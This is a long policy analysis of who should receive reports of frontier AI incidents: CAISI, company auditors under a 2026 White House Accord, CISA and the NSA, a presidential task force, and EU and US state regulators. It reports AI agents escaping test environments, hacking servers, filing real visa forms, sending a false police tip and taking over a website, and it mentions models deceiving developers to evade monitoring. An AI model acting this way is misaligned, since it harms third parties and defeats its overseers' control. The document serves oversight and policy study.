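In the month Trump signed the order, it became harder to argue that developers can cooperate without being sanctioned. The government placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, even though the company already had a testing agreement with CAISI. According to Forlini, the controls effectively took the models off the market. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again.

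Forlini does not connect the controls with any CAISI test, and CAISI had no authority to impose them. But if a developer suspects that a poor result from the testing institute will reach the government officials who control exports, it has the same reason to be cautious as it would with a regulator.

The government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 launched on 9 July, and Google said later that month that it had given officials early access to a cybersecurity model. Supporters of voluntary testing can cite both as signs that it works. But both companies had just seen the government remove a competitor's products from sale, so their cooperation is weak evidence that developers will submit to testing without such a threat.

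### Money, leadership and the right to publish

One of the main attractions of a government institute is that the public pays for the testing instead of the companies under test. But public funding also makes the institute dependent on politicians. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. The Frontier Model Forum alone has allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations since it began. CAISSI has to cover hacking, biology and chemistry for at least five developers that release new models every few months, and it has to compete with them for specialists.

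The institute's official purpose has changed with the government. The Biden administration set it up to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced systems. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the Commerce Department's complaint at the time about "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. The new centre was to help American companies innovate and to review foreign AI systems for their effect on US interests. SSTI, an organisation that follows US science and technology policy, listed voluntary standards and agreements with developers and private evaluators among the centre's tasks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the institute as industry's main point of contact in government.

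The centre's work changed much less at first. Tom's Hardware judged in May 2026 that its core function was still largely the same: testing frontier models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic kept sending it models under both administrations. The change of name and language in 2025 is therefore not good evidence that testing had weakened.

Leadership changes in 2026 did more damage. In April the White House forced out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and officials worried about his links to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. He had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take the post, so his treatment is likely to discourage other researchers from leaving developers for government. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three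 months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST took over as acting director. The centre still had no permanent leader in November.

CAISI also lost the ability to publish its findings. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to stop issuing public assessments while the government carried out the executive order, and to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The order's 60 days ran out at the start of August, and that month members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped. In November the Associated Press described the centre as still not publishing.

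Publication matters a great deal to a body with no other powers. A developer can disregard private advice, but a public report gives customers, journalists and legislators a reason to ask why it did so. The Associated Press compares the institute with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars to measure harm to passengers, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. Of these three tasks, CAISI now does only the testing. A developer could truthfully tell customers that the government had tested its model, and the customers would have no official report showing whether it did well.

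Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that moving closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. More money would help, but it would not restore the independence that makes a public tester's findings credible. A statute could protect the centre's budget and its right to publish. Lawmakers had drafted bills to give the centre permanent legal standing, but Congress had passed none by May.

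#### Why developers defended the institute

OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, and it was among the companies that discussed preserving the centre's power with administration officials. A stronger CAISI may have suited developers because the alternative in Washington was a larger role for security officials. Analysts told the Hindustan Times that developers might worry about such officials judging a model too risky and slowing its release, which CAISI could not do.

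OpenAI's support may still be sincere. A developer benefits from a competent outside test, and may also prefer a tester with no power to act on a bad result. Both motives lead to the same request, so the request is not evidence of which matters more. Not every industry figure wanted more testing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that an overzealous process could slow innovation whichever body ran it.

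#### What a second institute adds

Like CAISSI, UK AISI relies on developers' consent, but it has about eight times the funding, roughly $80 million a year according to Associated Press figures. It also answers to a different government, so if officials in Washington stop CAISSI from publishing, they have no direct authority over what UK AISI publishes. Under the 2024 memoranda, the two institutes planned to prepare feedback together, which would have let each check the other's interpretation of a result and reduced the work for developers.

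UK AISI's independence from Washington is limited because most leading developers are American. A company can refuse a foreign institute more easily than its own government, which buys its products and can regulate it. Export controls such as those of June 2026 could also prevent a willing American developer from sharing a model abroad. UK AISI's larger budget pays for better tests, but it does not give the institute access to an unreleased model that a developer or the US government withholds.

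### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator invited by the developer starts without public authority or classified knowledge, but can get much closer to the work. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI pledged to match it. Such evaluators are often called embedded because they would work inside the company throughout a model's development rather than only examine the finished model.

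The timing of recent incidents supports this approach. The four cases Anthropic reported began in evaluation environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents that occurred during testing. A review that begins 30 days before release would come too late to prevent such harm, because a model can cause it during development.

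An embedded evaluator could have inspected the escaped agent's test environment before the agent ran. After the escape, the evaluator could have read the logs, questioned the engineers and checked whether the repair worked. Government testers who receive a finished model can see how it behaves in their own environment, but they don't automatically learn how it behaved in the developer's. They also depend on the developer to send the right version. An evaluator with an employee's access could see whether the company had tested several versions and submitted the best-behaved one.

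Evaluators with permanent access can check whether anyone acted on their warnings. But because they work alongside the developer's staff, they may come to share the staff's assumptions, and they may hesitate to embarrass colleagues. Rotating the evaluators would reduce this risk, but they would know less about the company's systems.

A developer can end an evaluator's access unless a contract prevents it. If the developer also pays the evaluator, it controls both the evaluator's information and its income. Funding from a foundation or a government would remove the financial pressure, but the evaluator could still lose access after a disagreement with the developer.

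Closer access may also make publication harder. An evaluator who can read internal messages and inspect unreleased models will see trade secrets and security flaws, so the developer will reasonably want to check a report before it is published. A contract could let the developer remove details that would help a rival or an attacker, while leaving the evaluator free to publish the conclusions. It could also let the evaluator announce that access had ended, so that the developer could not secretly cut off a critic.

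The two pledges will be worth more if the companies put such terms in writing. Outsiders need to know who the evaluators are, which systems they can open, what they may publish and how much notice they get before the company can remove them. "Employee-level" is a loose standard by itself, because access varies widely among a large company's employees.

Embedded evaluators and government institutes could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. CAISI's tasks after 2025 included making agreements with private evaluators as well as developers. Under such an agreement, CAISI could give cleared evaluators tests based on classified knowledge to run during a model's development. The developer would still have to agree, and might well be less willing if it thought an evaluator's findings would reach the whole government.

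### The auditors promised in the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the agreement behind the December meeting on external auditors. The Accord relies on a different kind of outsider, an auditor or evaluator who checks whether a company's safety controls work. It sets out four layers of control, shown here with the dates CNA reported from the meeting.

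| Layer | What it should do | Dates reported in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
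| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

CAISSI tests what a model can do, whereas an auditor of this kind examines how the company notices and stops dangerous behaviour. For the escaped agent, an auditor would ask whether the developer's monitoring had raised an alarm, how quickly staff responded and whether they closed the gap. A developer can pass a test of its model and still have poor monitoring, so these audits cover something the government agreements leave out.

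The arrangement also covers companies outside the testing agreements. Meta signed the Accord, although it was not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May. Microsoft has a testing agreement but has not signed the Accord.

The companies choose and hire their own auditors. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the Accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both receive favourable reports after audits that differ greatly in depth. The timetable makes this more likely, because the companies have to hire their auditors a month before their minimum internal standards are due. The first auditors may have to help decide what counts as adequate and then judge whether their client meets that standard.

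The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could make later audits easier to compare. For now, the auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's board. Directors can order changes, which neither CAISSI nor an embedded evaluator can do, and they have a duty to take major risks to the company seriously. But the four layers do not require the company to publish the report or send it to the government, so outsiders may never find out if the board disagrees with the auditor.

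Nobody can enforce the Accord in court. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this approach with the June order, under which the government was to examine models before release. In less than four months, the administration's emphasis shifted from tests by officials to audits commissioned by the companies.

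The December deadlines make the promises easier to check. By 1 January, anyone can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. But a company could meet the deadline with a narrow contract, so the terms matter more than the name. The most important terms are whether the auditor can examine incident logs and unreleased models, and whether the company can end the contract after a critical report.

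## The case for security agencies and a federal reporting desk

When an AI agent enters a company's server, the company needs help the same day, preferably from someone who knows whether other companies are in the same position. An auditor may not read the record of the incident until months later.

Security agencies can sometimes provide this help because they hear from many organisations. In November 2026, CISA revised its online reporting form to help its analysts spot related attacks. According to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026), the form uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. When two companies describe a method in the same words, CISA can connect their reports and warn others who may be attacked next. CISA estimates that a report takes about 30 minutes, including gathering the facts.

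Suppose the escaped agent got into the server through a flaw in widely used login software. The Frontier Model Forum could pass the technical lesson to six AI companies, but the next victim might be a hospital or a water company that has never heard of the Forum. CISA's job includes warning such organisations.

Agencies can also compare a report with classified intelligence. A developer that finds a strange login in its records may not be able to tell whether its own AI agent or a foreign spy was responsible. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Priorities* that a few private laboratories face state-backed attackers that no company can handle alone. They want the government to share classified intelligence about these threats with the laboratories.

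An agency that responds quickly still cannot help until the developer notices the problem. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A reporting desk open day and night could have shortened only the time between detection and notification. Even prompt detection may not be enough. According to MeriTalk, participants in NIST's May workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. The case for the agencies therefore rests more on protecting later victims than on stopping an incident in progress.

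### What counts as a control incident

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to work with industry to include AI in the standards and methods of incident response teams. At the May workshop, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed dividing AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI. The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October cover a narrower class, the control incident, which need not involve harm.

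Under the definition that NIST, NSA and CISA wrote, an agent can cause a control incident by breaking limits that its operator only implied. A developer therefore cannot avoid the label by failing to write down that the agent should stay in its test environment. The definition excludes actions that an adversary directed. If an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, the agencies treat its actions as instructed. A control incident can occur in development, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

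A cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, a computer system or the information on it, whereas a control incident is caused by the AI system. An event can be either or both, as the examples below show. The classifications are judgements based on the agencies' definitions.

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A test agent breaks into another company's server without instructions | Yes | Yes |
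| A test agent submits real forms on a public government website | Probably | Probably not |
| An attacker's hidden instructions make an agent leak customer data | No | Yes |
| An agent makes an unauthorised payment from an account it was allowed to use | Yes, if significant | Not necessarily |
| An agent finds a way out of its environment, but a monitor stops it in time | Near miss | Possibly |

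The government website example really happened. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. Because the model did not hack anything, a system that recorded only break-ins might have missed the incident.

The agencies do not say how serious an action must be to count as "significant". They list severity scores among the areas for future work and, in the meantime, ask each developer to set its own criteria. Two companies could therefore classify the same event differently, and the stricter one would appear to have the worse safety record.

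Near misses are even harder to define, since much of what a developer finds in ordinary safety testing could qualify. But Hoefer makes a good argument for collecting them anyway, which is that a series of near misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, not just what failed once in an accident. Agencies could also learn which safeguards catch problems and which alarming behaviour rarely leads to harm.

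### What goes to which agency

A developer should notify victims, including third parties that were not the agent's final target, as National Law Review notes. If the escaped agent reached the server through a cloud company's network, the developer should notify the cloud company too. The developer should also give the affected parties' response teams a timeline and transcripts of what the agent did.

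Legally required reports, including any to CISA or law enforcement, come before the voluntary ones to CAISSI and the NSA. The agencies want the voluntary reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which computers it entered. The developer should also tell the public what happened, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

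This division of work is sensible because CISA knows how to protect the attacked system and CAISSI knows how to test the model responsible. But if the agent does something alarming that falls outside existing reporting law, CAISSI and the NSA will hear of it only if the developer chooses to tell them. CISA's form is also a poor fit for such events. It covers malware, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques and insider threats, and a model that fills in the wrong government form, for example, doesn't clearly belong in any of these categories.

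Participants in the May workshop identified another obstacle, which is that evidence from an incident may be spread among a model's developer, a cloud provider and a reseller, any of which may be slow to hand it over. ExecutiveGov reports that participants called for common formats for incident reports and for contracts requiring vendors to notify customers of incidents and provide evidence. NIST plans to set up a standing group of interested organisations and may revise its guide to sharing information about cyber threats. Much of what is needed to carry out the October practices therefore does not exist yet.

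### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump established the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate the administration's AI strategy and recommend how to oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders include Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman. The Force has 120 days to make its recommendations. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts them from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter, which puts the deadline in mid-February 2027.

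The Force made its first demand before that meeting, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip. It declared that developers must immediately report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reported that the Force called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but named no penalty and no way of checking compliance. RMF24's Polish-language *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reported that the Force also expected companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement, and that Clayton demanded "immediate and full transparency" from Anthropic towards those affected and the public.

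Within about a week, the White House told developers that reporting was compulsory, and three federal agencies told them that much of it was voluntary. The agencies were right about the law, because a task force cannot create a legal duty by issuing a statement. Developers may still have treated the demand as binding, because the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June and few would want to provoke officials who might do it again.

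In a television interview on 17 October, Clayton rejected the idea that a developer could escape blame because its agent had acted autonomously. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI products that hack websites, according to MeriTalk (2026). He wanted the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat", and he cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. However, the Force had not discussed any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

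Michael received the job of building the reporting system. It should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, so it will cover more than control incidents. A jailbreak normally doesn't count as a control incident under the October definition, because it starts with a person who sets out to defeat the safeguards. The broader scope would give officials a fuller picture of the danger, but Michael would have to decide which of the many jailbreaks developers encounter are worth reporting.

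#### From threats to incentives

In October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described an administration that had embraced legal liability to enforce AI safety. A month later the Force changed its approach. At a White House meeting on 12 November, officials urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, so that AI companies would be more willing to report. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays this account from an unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg.

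Reports differ on whom the relief would help. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes it as protection for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. On that reading, the owner of the server that the escaped agent entered would benefit, but the agent's developer would not, at least for that break-in. Either way, the task force was advising agencies on how to use their existing discretion, so companies could not rely on its advice as they could on a law.

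At the November meeting, Michael also described his work with AI companies on reporting protocols. The Force met the White House Accord's signatories on 3 December, but the milestones CNA reported from that meeting did not include a date for the reporting system. Two months after demanding immediate disclosure, the Force still had not publicly explained how its own channel would work.

### The proposed AI-ISAC

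The AI Action Plan also proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC, to circulate information about AI security threats among the operators of critical infrastructure. Several industries already have such centres, through which companies warn one another of attacks. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, would lead the new one with help from the national cyber director and what was then CAISI.

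An AI-ISAC could fill a gap left by the other venues. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement keeps warnings among its members, and the government may not share what developers report to the NSA. The centre could tell a power company that agents had begun to exploit a particular weakness without revealing which developer had reported it. But its status is unclear. National Law Review's summary of the October practices does not list it among the recipients of reports, and the plans that ExecutiveGov describes from the May workshop do not mention it.

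The idea has support among specialists. Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rank areas of work that could improve AI security. The experts ranked information and incident sharing second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. They ranked frameworks for responding to incidents third for cost-effectiveness.

The researchers first interviewed senior experts, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society refined and scored the proposals. Seven more experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. The cost-effectiveness score combined a proposal's importance, the effort it required and the amount of work already under way.

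With so few people scoring, inviting a few different experts could have changed the ranking. Some of the survey's authors also work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and auditing to AI developers, and Irregular staff helped design the method. The survey discloses this, and RAND, a research institute, had independent reviewers check for bias. The conflict matters more for the survey's recommendations on testing and auditing than for those on incident sharing. But the experts ranked trusted channels among laboratories, industry and government as a general goal, so their ranking supports better sharing but does not show that a federal agency should run it.

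### Overlapping desks

The developer of the escaped agent might have to deal with the server's owner, CISA, the police, CAISSI, the NSA and the channel that Michael is building. If it suspected a foreign government was involved, it might also call the Justice Department, which set up its Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), that unit deals with foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters that threaten American AI. The people who could answer all these agencies' questions would also be trying to contain the incident.

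A developer should not have to work out during an emergency which facts each agency needs. A prosecutor wants to know who broke the law, while CAISI wants to know why the model ignored its limits. One agency could receive a short first report and pass it to the others, which could ask their own questions later. CISA is a natural candidate because it already has a portal where companies can follow up on their reports. Michael's system could do the same job, but it will make the problem worse if it only operates alongside the existing channels.

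### Secrecy

Security agencies protect secrets well, which can make it harder for others to learn from an incident. The October practices encourage public disclosure but let the developer decide when it is appropriate. CAISSI might have compensated by publishing its own analysis of reports, but it was still not publishing assessments in November.

Victims also depend on the developer. Ariel Parnes, the Mitiga executive who counted the summer's agent incidents, argues in TechRadar that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The agencies ask developers to notify victims, but the practices give victims no remedy if the developer waits. Foreign victims are worse off because American agencies exist primarily to protect the United States. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia, and reporting to Washington sooner would have helped Australia only if American officials had passed the report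 on.

The NSA also has conflicting interests. It defends American networks and spies on foreign ones, so a flaw discovered by an AI agent could be useful to it until other countries learn about it. Even if the NSA never misused incident reports, a foreign company would have good reason to want to hear from the developer directly. The government could reduce this concern by promising that a voluntary report will never delay a warning to a victim.

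### Political control

Senior administration officials lead the Force, and its approach to companies that report incidents moved from threats to incentives in about a month. A developer deciding in January whether to be candid cannot know which approach will apply in March, when the Force's 120 days will have run out. Ferguson's position adds to the uncertainty because he helps lead the Force, which wants companies to report their failures voluntarily, and also runs an agency that, according to Shorouk News, took steps toward legal action against AI companies over product safety.

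Political leadership has some advantages. Clayton said the Force immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations its models had affected and patch their systems. A company is more likely to obey an official close to the president than a technical institute. But the same closeness would let officials go easy on a favoured company or pursue one they disliked. Putting the reporting desk in an agency with published rules would make both harder. In September, Senator Edward Markey proposed a separate safeguard, a five-member board without regulatory powers that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI.

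### A voluntary channel that may become compulsory

Developers also have to consider that the voluntary practices might become obligations. Clayton has said that the Force is considering mandatory reporting, and courts could give the practices some legal weight even without a new rule. National Law Review predicts that they will become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and used AI reasonably, so a company that ignores them now may have to defend that choice in court. It also predicts that the definitions of "control incident" and "near miss" will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and demands for evidence in lawsuits.

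Compulsory reporting would not necessarily be bad, because officials cannot count incidents reliably if the least careful developers stay silent. The uncertainty in the meantime is harder to defend. A useful report explains what failed, when the engineers knew and which safeguards were too weak. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same facts. The practices do not address legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. National Law Review therefore advises companies to consider having their lawyers direct incident investigations, which may leave CAISSI with a more guarded account than the engineers would have written.

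## The case for regulators with legal powers

Developers can legally ignore the October practices, leave the Frontier Model Forum or refuse an evaluator. Under a voluntary scheme, officials may therefore hear about many small failures but miss the worst ones, which developers have the most reason to hide. Regulators could penalize developers for not reporting, which would give them a reason to disclose the worst failures too.

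A legal duty to report incidents also helps careful companies, which can look worse than their rivals under voluntary reporting because they disclose more. When every developer has to report the same events, a long list of incidents is more likely to mean that a developer's models are unsafe than that it is unusually honest.

In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, California lawmakers acknowledged that the major developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily. They concluded that mandatory, standardized reporting was still necessary because not all developers gave consistent or sufficient information. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares developers' safety practices, looked for frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found no information on any. The EU's duty to report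 had already applied for several months, but officials could not yet enforce it. Although the companies may have had internal procedures, the duty had produced little that outsiders could see.

### Who must report, and when

The EU and California duties are in force, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares the three using California's SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). The code sets out one way for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to comply with the EU's AI Act.

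| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning highly capable models that could cause harm on a large scale | Developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations | The same developers, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York |
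| Trigger | A "serious incident"; the Code sets deadlines for disrupted critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | A "critical safety incident": access to model weights or loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain kinds of deception by a model | The same |
| Deadline | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the type of incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts enough to believe, that an incident occurred; 24 hours for imminent danger |
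| Recipient | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Exempt from public records requests; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Exempt from public records requests; yearly anonymised summary from 2028 |
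| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for large developers only |
| In force | Duty since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

The EU's fixed reporting deadlines, counted in days, come from the Code of Practice, which is optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. A developer that has not signed the Code must still report without undue delay, but it has no fixed deadline. The European Commission's draft guidance on incidents (2025) does not supply one, because it covers a separate duty on high-risk AI systems.

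The two states' definitions match because New York amended its law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the final version, signed on 27 March 2026, matched some key terms to California's but kept a much shorter deadline of 72 hours. New York also made it harder for a developer to postpone the deadline, because the 72 hours can start when the company learns facts that make an incident reasonably likely, even if its managers have not yet classified it.

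The states' penalties are small for large developers. A "large" developer has yearly revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of its revenue. The EU's 3% limit would allow a fine of more than $15 million for the same company. The states' reporting duties also apply to smaller developers that train a sufficiently large model, but neither law sets a fine for those that fail to report.

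A fine deters a company from staying silent about an incident only if someone might discover it. Both states accept reports from the public. California also protects employees who manage these risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation or a serious danger. Large developers must let such employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on the investigation. Companies that sign the EU Code commit to checking police and media reports for incidents and making it easier for users and other companies to report them.

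Both states also collect some information before anything goes wrong. Large developers must send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, which requires written notice to the office in California and the office's agreement in New York.

### An escaped agent that hurts nobody

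Suppose the escaped agent from the opening example, which was still being tested internally, hurt nobody when it entered the other company's server. Suppose also that the developer has signed the EU Code, and that all three laws cover both the developer and its model.

In the EU, the developer would probably have to report within five days of learning that its model was involved. The Code sets that deadline for "a serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks. The deadline would be two days if the agent had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. If the server held personal data, the developer would also have to consider the 15-day deadline for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

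The developer could raise two objections. One is that a break-in needs no report unless it causes a harm that the Act counts as a "serious incident". Article 3 of the Act covers death and serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not list cyberattacks, and under the Code the Act's definitions prevail in any conflict. But the developer would have difficulty explaining why it had signed a Code with a specific deadline for reporting cyberattacks.

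The other objection is that the model was still in testing. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists think the Act does not apply to such cases, because it generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But recital 115, an explanatory passage reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, and the Code covers a model's whole life. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the location of the server and its customers matters, because the developer might owe no report if the break-in had no effect in the EU.

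In California and New York, the developer would have to go through four definitions:

1. **Access to model weights.** Unauthorised access to the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, must lead to death or injury. The agent entered another company's server and hurt nobody, so this does not apply.
2. **Catastrophic harm.** Harm must result from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. An unsupervised cyberattack can create such a risk, but this one did nothing on that scale.
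3. **Loss of control.** The developer did lose control of the agent, but the law requires a report only if this causes death or injury.
4. **Deception.** The model must deceive its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Using a gap in the network settings is not deception by itself, so this probably does not apply either.

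Neither state therefore requires a report. California officials took the same view of the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A report might be required if the agent had falsified its logs to hide the connection, since the exercise was meant to test hacking, not deception. Even then, the developer would first have to judge whether the behaviour made a catastrophe materially more likely.

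State officials might still learn of the escape from a periodic summary of internal risks, if the developer's assessment covered it. A large developer would also have to report the escape if its published safety framework promised to report every one, because both states can fine large developers for failing to follow their frameworks.

None of the three AI laws requires the developer to tell the owner of the server, though other laws, such as those on data breaches, may.

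### What the EU AI Office can do

A state reporting office can review a report, pass it to other officials and include it in a yearly summary. The state's attorney general can sue for a fine. The EU's AI Office can investigate the model itself.

The Office may begin with a "structured dialogue", a discussion with the developer, and can then demand documents and other information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, each demand must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that the demand must also state the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. In the case of the escaped agent, the Office could ask for the logs, the network settings and any earlier warnings about the test environment.

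If a developer's answers are not enough to judge whether it has complied, the EU AI Office can evaluate the model. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, it can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the EU's scientific panel of independent experts. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* says the Office can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that a developer that refuses can face fines. UK AISI and CAISI, by contrast, can only ask for access.

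The Commission can then tell the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk that the evaluation found. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also restrict sales of the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Of the venues considered so far that have a standing duty to receive incident reports, the Commission has the strongest power. That power also gives the developer a reason to take the earlier questions seriously.

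In July 2026, the Commission was still negotiating how it could test Anthropic's Mythos model, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Anthropic had already let the EU's cybersecurity agency analyse the model but had not agreed terms with the Commission. Since these powers took effect on 2 August, the AI Office has been able to demand access where one of the legal grounds applies. It may still prefer to negotiate, because a cooperative developer can explain an unfamiliar system much faster than outsiders can work it out.

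#### What it has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq reports that some concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and that the recipients of these included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. That figure, which also appears in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), is therefore not a count of safety incidents under investigation.

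By October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, had confirmed an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic. Punto Informatico describes requests to both companies on the same safety subjects as those in August, so they may be the same requests. Hardwareluxx reported that the Commission had so far only asked for information and had not found a breach or imposed a sanction.

The duty to report may have produced some results. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes an official as saying that both companies told the Commission about their summer incidents before the public learned of them. They did so just before the enforcement powers took effect, so their motive may have been the existing duty, the approaching penalties or a wish to keep good relations with a new regulator.

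OpenAI also filed a report about agents that had taken over a German website for software developers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. The Commission's spokesman would not say when the Commission received it. Keeping the report's contents secret could protect the website and the investigation, but withholding the date mainly prevents outsiders from checking whether OpenAI reported promptly. Publishing the dates of reports would reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker or rival.

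### Illinois's audit duty and Australia's plan

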